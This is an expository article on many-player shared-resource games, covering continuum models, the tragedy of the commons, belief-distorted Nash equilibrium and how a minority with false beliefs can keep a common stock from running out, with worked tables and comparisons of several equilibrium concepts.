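# Steering Many-Player Resource Games Through the Beliefs of a Few Players

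## Many players, one resource

In a shared-resource game, each player's payoff depends on that player's own use of a resource and on everyone's total use. Fishing fleets that work the same sea play such a game, as do farmers who pump from the same aquifer. Game theorists call the total or average of all the players' choices the aggregate. In the games that follow, players affect one another only through the aggregate. For example, a fisher cares how many fish the others leave behind, but not which boats took the rest.

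When very many players share a resource, no single player can shift the total use, so each has a reason to take as much as suits them. The resource may then collapse even though all of them wanted to keep it. The question here is whether a small share of players with a different belief, true or false, can change that outcome. People who run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) now face this question in practice, because many agents may draw on the same pool of computing power, quota of calls to a provider's interface (API) or budget.

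### Equilibrium and the tragedy of the commons

The standard prediction for a game among self-interested players is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler (2020), in *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games*, give the example of commuters who choose each day which bridge to take into a city. Traffic is in equilibrium when no driver would save time by switching bridges while the others stay where they are. This requires drivers to guess correctly what the others will do, which is demanding, but they need to guess only how the cars divide among the bridges, and that pattern is much the same from day to day.

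An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and when they share a resource it is often bad for all of them. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons, after a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin about herders on an open pasture. Each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. In *The tragedy of the commons in dynamic context*, the mathematician Agnieszka Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel defines the tragedy broadly as the inefficiency of markets and individual rationality when agents use common resources. Her examples include high-seas fisheries, antibiotic resistance, radio interference and satellite debris. *Harvesting the Commons* models the pasture as a two-stage game in which herdsmen first decide whether to enter and then choose the size of their herds. As the cost of entry approaches zero, the number who enter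 grows without limit, and the total rent from the pasture (what all the herdsmen together earn above their costs) falls to zero.

When others do more of something, a player may want to do less or more of it, depending on the game. Choices are strategic substitutes if the player wants to do less, as with going to a bar that is pleasant only while it is half empty. They are strategic complements if the player wants to do more, as with joining a messaging service that the player's friends already use.

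### A continuum of players

In a model with a million fishers, each boat changes the total catch by about a millionth, and the theorist has to carry that term through every calculation even though it hardly matters. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel (2013), in *Open and Closed Loop Nash Equilibria*, grants that such models can be built but finds them very inconvenient. Theorists therefore often replace the million players with a continuum, with one player for every point on the interval from 0 to 1. The size of a group is the length it covers, so the players between 0 and 0.1 make up a tenth of the population, and a single player has size zero. Robert Aumann used such a population to study markets in 1964, and David Schmeidler brought it to noncooperative games in 1973. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues recall that Schmeidler came to the problem through a side job with a team advising on transport in Tel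 Aviv.

The total catch is now an integral over the interval. If one player, or any finite number of players, switches from catching nothing to catching the maximum, the integral does not change, so each player is negligible. Because a set of players of size zero does not affect the aggregate, theorists slightly modify the definition of Nash equilibrium and impose its condition only on "almost every" player, meaning all players outside some set of size zero. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel (2003), in *Static and dynamic equilibria in stochastic games with continuum of players*, states the equivalent condition that almost no player has an incentive to change strategy.

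A group of players can change the average even though no single member can. Suppose everyone takes one unit, and then the players between 0 and 0.1 cut back to half a unit. The average falls from 1 to 0.95, but it would fall just as far if any one of them had not cut back, so each member has little reason to take part. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel warns that treating such groups as single players gives substantially different results, even when all the members are identical and choose the same strategy. The results differ because a group that decides as one considers its effect on the total, while members who decide separately have no individual effect to consider.

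Negligibility also changes how players deal with the future. A player large enough to affect the stock has to consider what today's catch will do to next year's stock, while a negligible player faces the same stock next year whatever they do today. For games in which the players share one stock and have no private stocks, Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel restates her earlier theorem that a plan of play is an equilibrium of the long game exactly when the choices in each period are an equilibrium of that period taken alone, so long as almost every player's payoff is finite. Players can therefore ignore the long run when choosing what to do, even if they care about it a good deal. Five fishing nations can watch one another and punish the one that overfishes, but in a continuum nobody can detect one player's deviation by looking at the aggregate, so threats don't work either.

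Real populations are finite, so using a model with a continuum of players needs justification. *The equilibrium properties of obvious strategy profiles in games with many players* (Chen, Wu and Xu, 2024) shows that, under a continuity assumption, players in a large finite game are in approximate equilibrium if each uses the randomised strategy they would use in a symmetric equilibrium of the continuum game. The approximation improves as the number of players grows. The result depends heavily on the continuity assumption, and the approximation fails in the ecosystem model below.

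### The common ecosystem

Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel (2015), in *Belief distorted Nash equilibria*, takes up a model that she had first analysed ten years earlier. A large population lives off one renewable resource and starves without it. Write X(t) for the stock in period t, S_i(t) for the amount that player i takes, and u(t) for the average of those amounts over all players. The stock follows

X(t+1) = X(t) − max(0, u(t) − ζX(t)),

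where ζ (zeta), a positive number, is the rate of regeneration. If the players take no more than the regrowth ζX(t), the stock stays as it is. If they take more, it shrinks by the excess. It never grows, so whatever the players lose is lost for good. Each of them may take anything up to (1+ζ)X(t), which is the stock together with its regrowth, and if they all take that much nothing remains.

Player i's payoff is the sum over all periods of ln S_i(t)/(1+r)^t, where r is a positive discount rate. The higher r is, the less the future counts. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of the catch is worth the same, and a catch of zero counts as minus infinity, so one period without a catch outweighs any number of good ones.

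The model has two versions, one with n players who each have weight 1/n and one with a continuum of players. Since u is an average, a larger n splits the same population into more independent decision-makers without adding people. With n = 1, a single authority decides for everyone, and its choice is the benchmark for what the population could have achieved.

#### Finitely many players

With any finite number of players, the stock never runs out in equilibrium. It would run out only if all of them took the maximum in the same period, and each would then get a payoff of minus infinity. Any one player could avoid this by taking, say, half the maximum in that period and every later one, because each player has weight 1/n, so the stock stays positive if even one takes less than the maximum.

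To find how much the players take, we look for an equilibrium in which each takes the same fixed fraction z of the current stock. A player first needs to know what a larger stock is worth. Doubling today's stock doubles every future catch, which adds ln 2 to the player's utility in each period. The discount weights 1, 1/(1+r), 1/(1+r)², … add up to (1+r)/r, so a stock of X is worth ((1+r)/r)·ln X to each player, plus a constant.

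Now let one player take s while the others take zX. The next stock is

X′ = (1+ζ)X − (1 − 1/n)zX − s/n,

and the player chooses s to maximise ln s + (1/r)·ln X′, where 1/r is the factor (1+r)/r discounted by one period. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/s = 1/(nrX′), or s = nrX′. In a symmetric equilibrium s = zX and X′ = (1+ζ−z)X, and solving for z gives

z = nr(1+ζ)/(1+nr), so that X(t+1) = X(t)·(1+ζ)/(1+nr).

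When nr is smaller than ζ, the players would take less than the regrowth under this formula. The stock cannot grow, so the regrowth they left would be wasted, and they take ζX instead. The equilibrium rate is therefore the larger of ζ and the formula's value.

Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel's published formula is nr(1+r)/(1+nr), but the first-order condition gives 1+ζ in place of 1+r. The 1+r is most likely a misprint. The two versions agree when r = ζ, but with r = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05, the published rate exceeds the permitted maximum of 1.05 when there are more than 210 players.

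The table works the corrected formula through for r = ζ = 0.05 and a starting stock of 1.

| Decision-makers | Amount each takes, relative to the stock | Stock remaining after one period | Each player's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | −63 |
| 20 | 52.5% | 52.5% | −284 |
| 1,000 | 102.9% | 2.1% | −1,630 |

The single authority takes exactly what regrows, so the stock lasts forever. With twenty players, less than 1% of the stock is left after eight periods, and with a thousand players, about 0.04% is left after two. All the players would be better off if everyone followed the 5% rule, but none of them will follow it alone.

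The number of players enters the formula only through the product nr. So n players with discount rate r run down the stock exactly as a lone owner with discount rate nr would, and twenty people who discount the future at 5% act like one person who discounts it at 100%. *Harvesting the Commons* makes the same observation about herdsmen, who overgraze as though each discounted the pasture's output at a higher rate than the group would have chosen. The stock holds steady as long as nr is at most ζ, so at ζ = 0.05 and r = 0.01, up to five players can share it without running it down.

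#### The continuum

In the continuum, the term s/n vanishes from the equation for the next stock, so players no longer have a reason to hold back. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel shows that every Nash equilibrium then gives almost every player a payoff of minus infinity. If a group of positive size had finite payoffs in some equilibrium, the stock would have to last forever, since an empty stock means starvation. But no single player affects the stock, so each does best by taking the maximum in every period. Almost every player therefore takes the maximum in the first period, which leaves no stock for the second and contradicts the assumption of finite payoffs.

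Any plan of play that empties the stock after finitely many periods is also an equilibrium. Once the stock is sure to run out, every player gets minus infinity whatever they do, so nobody can gain by deviating. This includes strange cases, such as a population that lives within the regrowth for a thousand periods and then eats everything at once. The theorem shows that the players end up with nothing, but it doesn't determine when, because the logarithm makes all ruinous outcomes equally bad.

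As n grows, z rises towards 1+ζ and the payoffs in the last column of the table fall towards minus infinity, so in these respects the finite games approach the continuum. But even with a million players, taking the maximum is not even approximately an equilibrium, because any one player could move from minus infinity to a finite payoff by taking less. The guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove depends on continuity, which fails here because ln X has no finite value at zero. The continuum is therefore a good guide to how fast a large population will run down this stock, but a poor guide to whether the last of it will disappear.

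#### Collapse in other models

The fishery in Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel's 2003 paper suggests that collapse does not depend on the logarithm. Its payoffs are ordinary profits, which are never infinite. The cost of catching a fish rises as the fish thin out, so below a certain stock nobody fishes. In equilibrium, almost every fisher takes as much as their equipment allows whenever the stock is above a certain higher level. If their combined capacity exceeds the population's growth, they reduce the stock to that level. The fish could survive there if not for disasters or epidemics, which may strike in any season and kill a fixed quantity of them. If one such loss is enough to wipe out the reduced stock even after a season's regrowth, the species dies out with probability one.

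A resource can survive even when many players extract from it. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) studies several "greedy" authorities, each of which sets the rate at which its own population extracts from a common resource, while one "responsible" population helps to restore it. An authority's payoff is its extraction rate times the long-run resource level. Infinitely many equilibria destroy the resource, because no single authority's restraint would help if the others already extract more than the responsible population can restore. Exactly one symmetric equilibrium preserves the resource. The resource level in that equilibrium falls as the number of greedy populations grows, but for some parameter values it stays above zero however many there are. Each authority in this model can see how its own extraction affects the resource,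 whereas players in a continuum never can unless they are mistaken about the game they are in.

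## Equilibrium when players hold false beliefs

In a Nash equilibrium, players know the game, including how fast the stock regrows, how many others draw on it and how little their own catch affects it. A player who is wrong about any of these may behave differently. Experience does not always correct the mistake, because players see only the results of the choices they made.

Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel takes her motivating example from the ozone layer. Many deodorant sprays contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, but no single consumer's deodorant made a noticeable difference. Environmental campaigns persuaded some consumers that their choice counted. These consumers cut back, emissions fell, and the ozone hole stopped growing. Anyone who had thought "if I stop, the hole will shrink" could take this as confirmation, whatever the real cause. The hole would have stopped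 growing even if that person had kept spraying, but nobody could observe that.

### Belief-distorted Nash equilibrium

Her concept for such cases is the belief-distorted Nash equilibrium (BDNE). It applies to multi-period games in which players observe the stock and past aggregates but not each other's choices.

In this theory, a belief is a set of futures. If player i has observed the history H up to period t and is considering action a, B_i(t, a, H) is the set of all future paths of the stock and the aggregate that the player thinks possible after that action. The set may contain one path or many, without probabilities, and may differ between actions. A fisher might think that the stock will last if they take one tonne but may collapse if they take two.

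The player judges each action by its anticipated payoff,

(today's payoff from a) + V_i/(1+r),

where r is the discount rate. To find V_i, the player works out, for each path in the belief set, the most they could earn from tomorrow onwards if that path came about. V_i is the lowest of these amounts, so the player counts on the worst future they think possible and assumes that they will make the best of it. The rule resembles one that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989 to explain why people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. Today's payoff in the formula is the real one, given what everyone else actually does today. Players can be wrong only about the future.

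A set of choices is a pre-BDNE if, in every period, almost every player picks an action with the highest anticipated payoff. It is a BDNE if the actual path is also always one that almost every player thought possible given the action they took. This condition never tests players' beliefs about the actions they did not take, even though those beliefs are often the reason for their choice.

The same beliefs can lead to several pre-BDNEs, and only some of these may agree with the beliefs. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel calls beliefs potentially self-verifying if at least one pre-BDNE agrees with them, and perfectly self-verifying if a BDNE exists for them and every pre-BDNE agrees with them. Players who act on perfectly self-verifying beliefs never see anything they had ruled out.

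### Three beliefs about a shared stock

The common ecosystem from the previous section, where a player who catches nothing in a period suffers an infinite loss, illustrates these definitions. Twenty players share a stock of 1 that regenerates at a rate of 0.05, so each may take up to 1.05. All twenty wrongly think they are negligible.

Suppose they also believe that the stock will be gone tomorrow whatever they do. Since they expect to starve, every action has an anticipated payoff of minus infinity, and any set of choices is a pre-BDNE. But the belief comes true only if all twenty take the full 1.05 today. If any of them takes less, they all see they were wrong. The belief is therefore potentially but not perfectly self-verifying. When it comes true, the players destroy in one period a stock they could have kept forever. Twenty correctly informed players never do this in equilibrium.

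If the players believe only that the stock *may* be gone tomorrow, they still assume the worst case, and taking everything is again a BDNE. If the futures they consider possible always include the path that correctly informed players would produce, that path is now a BDNE too. If they think every future is possible, every set of choices is a BDNE and the belief is perfectly self-verifying, but only trivially, because it excludes nothing. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel notes that this case is rare and depends on the infinite loss making players indifferent among all their actions.

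Players who believe that the stock will always stay at its current level expect the same future whatever they take. They therefore have no reason to leave anything, and each takes 1.05. The next day the stock is gone, which all of them had ruled out. This belief has no belief-distorted Nash equilibrium (BDNE) and is not even potentially self-verifying.

With a continuum of players, each would be right to think themselves negligible, and the three results would be the same. None of these beliefs gives anyone a reason to hold back, because players who expect collapse and players who expect stability both think the future does not depend on them. The first group is indifferent, and the second takes everything.

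### When false beliefs change nothing

A more general result covers repeated games, in which players face the same situation every period and carry no stock from one period to the next. Suppose there is a continuum of players, payoffs and anticipated payoffs are bounded, and each player's belief about the future, however false, does not depend on their own action. Then a set of choices is a pre-BDNE exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. Because V_i is the same finite number for every action, it does not affect which action is best. Each player therefore maximises today's payoff given today's aggregate, as a negligible player does in a Nash equilibrium.

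The El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur introduced in 1994, is a good example. Each evening people decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too full. In Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel's version, staying at home has a payoff of 0 and going has a payoff of ½ − u, where u is the share of the population at the bar. If more than half went, they would all do better at home, and if fewer than half went, everyone at home would want to go. With a continuum of players, half the population therefore goes every night. Some may expect the bar to be packed all next month and others may expect it to be empty, but this does not affect tonight's decision. Next month's attendance will contradict these beliefs, so they do not form a BDNE, but attendance is still one half.

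Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel states that the game has no equilibrium without randomisation when the number of players is odd, because an odd number cannot be split in half. This is true only if players ignore their own effect on the crowd. With 101 people, 50 at the bar is an equilibrium under her payoffs, because each of the 50 earns slightly more than 0, while a 51st would push the share above one half and earn slightly less than 0. She uses the odd case as her example of a game that has no Nash equilibrium and therefore no BDNE under any beliefs, so that claim needs a different example.

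Players have perfect foresight if they believe that the path that actually occurs is the only possible one, whatever they do. In a game with a continuum of players, this belief is correct because no single player can change the path. Under a related theorem, which also covers games with a shared stock, the pre-BDNEs under perfect foresight are exactly the Nash equilibria if payoffs are bounded. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a BDNE, so allowing false beliefs can only add to the possible outcomes.

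The argument for repeated games also applies to a shared stock, so long as anticipated payoffs are finite. If players expect the same future whatever they do, they choose based only on today's payoff. A belief therefore gives a negligible player a reason for restraint only if it makes the future that player expects depend on their own action. Fishers who think the stock is in danger, for example, must also think that their own catch affects it. The next section shows what a small group with such a belief can achieve.

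A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two players shows simply how much false beliefs can change the outcome. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Two players who cooperate unconditionally are not in a Nash equilibrium, because either could defect and go unpunished. But suppose each believes that the other will cooperate forever after if they cooperate this round, and defect forever after if they defect this round. With a discount rate of r per round, each then expects a payoff of 5 + 1/r from defecting now. Each expects 3 + 5/r from cooperating now, because they plan to defect from the next round on and believe the other will keep cooperating regardless. Cooperating now is therefore better at any discount rate below 200%. A real threat to retaliate forever would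 sustain cooperation only up to 100%.

The next day each player reasons the same way and puts the betrayal off again. Each sees the other cooperate, as they expected, so this is a BDNE. Neither ever receives the 5 per round they anticipated, but the test compares beliefs with what players observe about the aggregate and the stock (here, the other player's moves), not with their payoffs.

### One market, several kinds of equilibrium

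Game theorists have proposed several other kinds of equilibrium for players with false beliefs. In all of them, players do what is best given their beliefs, but they differ in what players can be wrong about and why the false beliefs last. A Cournot duopoly, a market with two firms, illustrates the differences.

Two firms each choose how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 1 minus their total output. The firms share demand much as fishers share a stock, since every unit one firm sells lowers the price for both. If one firm produces s, the other's best reply is (1 − s)/2, so outputs are strategic substitutes. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. Each would earn more, 1/8, if both produced only 1/4.

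| Equilibrium | What players can be wrong about | Condition on the belief | Outputs it allows in this market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nothing | It is true | 1/3 each |
| Self-confirming | What others would do in situations that never arise | It agrees with what players observe | 1/3 each, if the firms see each other's output |
| Subjective | How their surroundings respond at once to their own action | It agrees with observed frequencies | 1/3 each, or 1/2 each |
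| BDNE | How the future will unfold after their action | The actual path is one they thought possible | 1/3 each, if firms think that today's output does not affect later prices |
| Berk–Nash | Anything outside the set of models they consider | It fits the data best within that set | 0.4 each, if both firms think the price half as sensitive to output as it is |
| Biased-belief | What the other player is doing | No other bias would earn them more | 1/3 each, or 1/2 and 1/4 |

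#### Self-confirming and subjective equilibrium

In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine introduced in 1993, players know the structure of the game but may be wrong about how others would react to moves that nobody makes. For example, a firm that never enters a market may always overestimate how hard the firms in it would fight back. Heller and Winter (2019) point out in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* that when two players move once and see each other's action, there are no untested reactions, so self-confirming equilibria are the same as Nash equilibria.

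In the subjective equilibrium of Kalai and Lehrer, players can be much further from the truth. They may not know how many other players there are, or even that they are in a game. Each player assigns probabilities to how their surroundings will respond to their action, and these probabilities have to match the frequencies they observe. Suppose both firms in our market think the price is 0 whatever they produce. Every output then seems equally good to them, and if each happens to produce 1/2, the price is indeed 0. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel recounts that Kalai and Lehrer similarly proved that n identical firms can end up with the output and price of perfect competition.

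She adds that firms can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate their influence. In a continuum of firms, no firm can affect the price, and the only Nash equilibrium is the competitive one. But if every firm believes that the price reacts to its output as it would in a market with n firms, they all restrict their output accordingly, and the price they see is the one they expected.

BDNE allows neither of these outcomes if firms think that their output today has no influence on later prices. The firms know how today's price reacts to today's output, so they reach the Nash equilibrium, whether there are two of them or a continuum. Subjective equilibrium treats each period separately, so it cannot represent a player who holds back today for fear of what happens later. It produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if each player believes that the other punishes a defection within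 the same round, even though both move at once.

#### Berk–Nash equilibrium

A player's mistake may also lie in the range of explanations they consider. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines an equilibrium in which each player has a set of models of how actions lead to consequences, and the true model may not be in the set. Each player adopts the model that fits best, meaning the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from actual ones), and acts on it. The data depend on what the players do, so beliefs and behaviour have to settle together. When the set includes the true model, the result is a Nash equilibrium if the data single out one model, and a self-confirming equilibrium if they leave several open.

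One of their examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. The students' results vary purely by chance, so they usually do better after a bad performance and worse after a good one. An instructor who does not consider the role of chance will conclude that criticism helps and praise does harm, and further experience will only support that conclusion.

*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) works through the Cournot case. Its equilibrium concept is slightly different because firms learn from all their encounters together, but the calculation is the same for a firm that meets only one kind of rival. Suppose firm 1 is convinced that an extra unit of output lowers the price by k, when it really lowers it by 1, and uses observed prices to estimate how high demand is. Firm 2 understands the market. Firm 1 then produces 1/(1 +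 2k). With k = 1/2, firm 1 produces 1/2, firm 2 responds with 1/4, and the price is 1/4. Firm 1 concludes that the price would be 0.625 if nobody produced anything (it would really be 1), so its model predicts a price of 0.625 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.25, which matches the actual price.

The mistaken firm earns 1/8, more than the 1/9 it would earn if it knew the truth, because its rival produces less. If both firms make the same mistake, each produces 0.4 and earns 0.08, less than if both knew the truth.

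#### Biased-belief equilibrium

Heller and Winter build this kind of advantage into their definition of equilibrium. In a biased-belief equilibrium, each player has a rule that determines what it believes the other is doing, given what the other is actually doing. Each player responds to that belief, and neither could earn a higher real payoff with a different rule. Accurate beliefs are not stable by this standard in the Cournot market, because if both firms held them, one could gain by becoming convinced that the other produces nothing. It would then produce 1/2, the other firm would notice and cut back to 1/4, and the firm with the false belief would earn 1/8. The Nash outputs are stable if each firm believes that the other produces 1/3, whatever the other actually produces, because then neither can gain by committing to a different output.

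For games with strategic substitutes, Heller and Winter find that players whose actions are not at the limits of their available range tend towards wishful thinking. In the Cournot market, each firm believes its rival produces no more than it actually does, and at least one firm produces at least as much as in the Nash equilibrium. Such wishful thinking makes sharing harder. With strategic complements it helps, because players contribute more when they expect others to contribute more.

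He and Libgober find that the most profitable misconception in their duopoly includes an "illusion of control", in which a firm thinks that the price depends only on its own output. Such illusions are profitable only because the other firm sees them and responds. In a continuum nobody responds to a single player, so a false belief that changes what a player does can lower that player's payoff but never raise it. He and Libgober note a similar result in their own model. If the game is always the same, and players know what others do but cannot tell whether an opponent is misinformed, then misinformed players never outperform those with a correct model. People who spare a commons because they overrate their own influence are in this position, since each of them would be better off taking the maximum, although they may never see anything that contradicts their belief.

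#### Estimated equilibrium in a continuum

For continuum games without a stock, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues combine several of these ideas in the ε-estimated equilibrium. Each player has a belief about what share of the population takes each action, and plays a best response to that belief. A function measures the discrepancy between the belief and the evidence available to that player, and this discrepancy must be no greater than a small number ε for almost every player. Depending on the function, the result is a version of self-confirming equilibrium, of Berk–Nash equilibrium, or of an equilibrium in which players are right about their own neighbours but may be wrong about everyone else. Under mild conditions, such equilibria exist for every positive ε.

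In this framework, players can misjudge the aggregate but cannot believe that they influence it. A firm can think that total output is lower than it is, but not that its own output affects the price. If everyone observes the distribution of actions exactly, the equilibria are Nash equilibria. If players see less, the outcome can be very different. Suppose the people in the El Farol game learn only their own payoff each evening. They could all stay at home because each thinks the bar is full. Staying at home pays 0 however many people are at the bar, so nobody finds out that it is empty. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a nearly identical game that has an equilibrium of this kind but no Nash equilibrium. In Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel's version, players see the attendance, and the bar is half full every night.

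### Is it enough that nothing contradicts a belief?

This test is arguably very weak. In the common ecosystem, the belief that anything may happen passes it, and any plan of play that eventually empties the stock is a BDNE for some beliefs. Beliefs that contradict each other can pass it in the same game. *Games with Distorted Information and Self-Verification of Beliefs* (Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel, 2010) applies an earlier version of the concept to a simplified stock exchange. There, the belief that prices follow a share's fundamental value and the belief in a speculative bubble that never ends are both potentially self-verifying.

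She replies that players are like scientists whose data depend on the model they started from. They adopt a model, act on it and compare the results with its predictions. If everything they observe agrees with the model, they have no reason to change it. This test excludes some beliefs, such as the belief that the stock will always stay as it is, and she holds that nobody could rationally maintain a belief that is not even potentially self-verifying. She also rejects the looser test, common in evolutionary game theory, under which players keep their beliefs as long as their payoffs are what they expected. A player who sees something they thought impossible has a reason to think again, even if they earned what they expected.

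This is a good defence of the players, but it leaves open how they come to hold one belief and not another. Esponda and Pouzo go further by showing that if players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel assumes no rule for updating beliefs, so we can conclude from a BDNE that a belief can last once players hold it, but not that they are likely to come to hold it.

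Players with false beliefs could sometimes discover the truth by experiment, but this is harder when their beliefs allow for more outcomes. If one of the two firms that think the price is always 0 cut its output from 1/2 to 1/4, it would see the price rise to 1/4 without losing any profit. Similarly, a fisher who is certain that one large catch will ruin the stock by next season can take one and see that the stock is still there. A fisher who thinks only that a large catch might ruin the stock learns much less from this, because they already thought the stock might survive. They may well go back to small catches the season after.

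## How a few believers can keep a commons from running out

A continuum of correctly informed players sharing a common ecosystem always ends up with nothing. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel proves that a group of believers can prevent this, however small their share of the population. The believers wrongly think that their own catch could destroy the stock, so they take less than they could. Even if everyone else understands the game perfectly and takes the maximum, the stock never runs out, though it does become very small.

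### The belief and the proof

Let ν (nu) be the believers' share of the population, which can be any positive number. Each believer has in mind a limit α (alpha), a share of the current stock below the maximum of 1+ζ. Believers think that if they personally take more than α, the stock may be gone from the next period on. They are sure that if they keep to α, the stock will never run out and will shrink by no more than some fixed percentage per period.

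Players judge each action by the worst future they think possible. A believer thinks a catch above α may be followed by an empty stock, an infinite loss that no catch today can make up for. After a catch of α or less, the worst case is a stock that shrinks by a fixed percentage each period. Its logarithm then falls by the same amount each period, and with discounting these losses add up to a finite number. The believer therefore prefers any catch up to α to any catch above it. Since the believer expects the same future from all catches up to α, the largest, α, is best.

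Now suppose that everyone else takes the maximum. The average catch is

u(t) = (1−ν)(1+ζ)X(t) + ναX(t),

and the equation for the stock becomes

X(t+1) = ν(1+ζ−α)X(t).

Both ν and 1+ζ−α are positive, so if there is any stock in one period, there is some in the next. The other players cannot cancel the believers' restraint, because they already take as much as they can. If some of them take less, more stock is left.

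For the beliefs to be self-verifying, nobody can see anything they had ruled out. In Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel's construction, everyone counts the path that actually occurs among the possible futures, and nobody expects a faster decline. Believers expect this only if they take at most α, while the others expect it whatever they take. Since the others expect the same finite future from every action, they take the maximum. Only one outcome is then possible, and it agrees with what both groups expected. The beliefs are therefore perfectly self-verifying, although the believers are wrong about what would happen if they took more.

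The others correctly believe that the stock will last and that their own catch makes no difference to it. The believers' restraint therefore survives in a population where most people are right about their own effect on the stock.

### How much is left

Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel's proof sets α = ζ + ½. With ζ = 0.05, each believer takes 55% of the stock and everyone else takes 105%, which is the whole stock plus its regrowth. If a tenth of the population believes, the average catch is 100% of the stock, and the stock falls to 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of its previous level in every period. A billion fish would fall to less than one after seven periods. The stock has still not run out in the model, because the model allows fractions of a fish.

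The table gives other combinations, again with ζ = 0.05.

| Share of players who believe | Amount each believer takes, relative to the stock | Stock left after one period | Stock left after five periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 5% | 0.00003% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 5% | 90% | 59% |
| 95.3% | Almost nothing | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

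If each believer takes only what would be their fair share of the regrowth, α equals ζ and the formula reduces to X(t+1) = νX(t). The percentage of the stock that survives each period is then simply the percentage of players who believe. A constant stock requires everyone to believe, unless the believers take even less than their share to make room for the rest. The condition for a constant stock is

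ν(1+ζ−α) ≥ 1,

so even if believers take almost nothing, they must make up at least 1/1.05, or about 95%, of the population. They cannot take exactly nothing, because a period without a catch is as bad for them as an empty stock.

Adding 10% believers to a continuum of players does little to preserve the stock. With r = 0.05, it leaves 5% of the stock each period, the same share that 400 correctly informed players would leave in equilibrium.

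The players are still much better off with believers than without them. Without believers, everyone gets minus infinity. With them, the believers' total payoff is about −1,271 and the others' is about −1,257, though everyone would get −63 if they all took 5%.

### Is it enough to educate a small group?

Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel concludes from this result that many outcomes in which the stock survives, including the equilibrium of the n-player game, can arise with a continuum of players, and that it is enough to educate "a small subset of the set of players". The same idea is central to *When Beliefs About Future Create Future* (Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel, 2014), which examines the ecosystem model as a question of environmental policy.

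The proofs show only that a small group can keep the stock above zero. The group cannot by itself produce the n-player equilibrium, in which all players hold back equally. Players take the maximum if they think the stock is safe whatever they do, so nearly everyone would have to learn the belief to reach that equilibrium.

She bases the stronger claim on a proposition that any plan of play is a BDNE if a group of positive size always takes less than the maximum. Her short proof refers to the beliefs described above, which cover only the case in which everyone outside the group takes the maximum. The proposition is still true, but for a less interesting reason. As noted earlier, every plan is a BDNE if all players think that every future is possible. In that case nobody needs to learn anything, and restraint is only one of many things the players might do.

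A minority of believers can at least match the speed at which n players run down the stock. To match a thousand players, who leave 2.1% of the stock each period, about 4% of a continuum of players must believe and take 55%. To match twenty players, who leave 52.5%, half the population must believe and take almost nothing. A small group is therefore enough only to match an outcome that is already close to collapse.

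### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that an empty stock is infinitely bad. Suppose instead that a player's payoff is the size of the catch, as for a fleet that sells fish at a fixed price. With 10% believers and a limit of 55% again, a believer who keeps to the limit gets 0.55 today from a stock of 1. The stock actually falls to 5% of its previous level each period, so the believer must think this possible if observations are never to contradict the belief. At a discount rate of 5%, all later catches on that path are worth at most 0.0525 today, which brings the total to about 0.60. Taking the maximum now gives more, 1.05, even if nothing is left afterwards.

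So these believers take everything, although they still think doing so may destroy the stock. Keeping to 55% would be worthwhile for them only if at least 68% of the population did the same. In the original model, the belief changes a small minority's behaviour because the logarithm makes even a tiny remaining stock infinitely better than none.

The result also depends on players being able to catch the whole stock at once. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel sets the maximum catch at (1+ζ)X because this gives the most interesting results. If the limit were X, players could never take the regrowth as well as the stock. With ζ = 0.05, the stock would then fall to 5% of its previous level each period, even if everyone took the maximum and nobody held a false belief. Cutting everyone's capacity by about 5% has the same effect on the stock as persuading a tenth of the population to take 55%.

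Many real populations cannot recover once they fall below a certain size, but the model has no such minimum. If a stock dies out below a tenth of its starting level, the 10% who believe and take 55% cannot save it for even one period. When 90% believe and take only 5%, the stock falls below that level after 22 periods. *Behavioral patterns behind the demise of the commons* describes an experiment with a virtual forest that had such a threshold. About half of the 31 groups of participants in China and Spain passed the threshold or were on course to, and only two groups settled at the forest's maximum sustainable yield. The model's common ecosystem is harsher than nature in one respect, however, because its stock can never grow back after a decline.

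Believers do not have to assume the worst for a similar result to hold. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel obtains one in a version of the theory in which players assign probabilities to possible futures and maximise their expected payoff. Any positive probability of an infinite loss makes the expected payoff minus infinity, so a believer who sees a one-in-a-billion risk of such a loss behaves like one who always assumes the worst. If losses were finite, the size of the risk would matter, and believers might accept a small one. In the probabilistic version, players judge a path by its likelihood, meaning its probability divided by that of the most probable path. A BDNE requires the actual path to be the most probable one, and some beliefs of the kind described here meet this requirement.

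### Would the believers keep believing?

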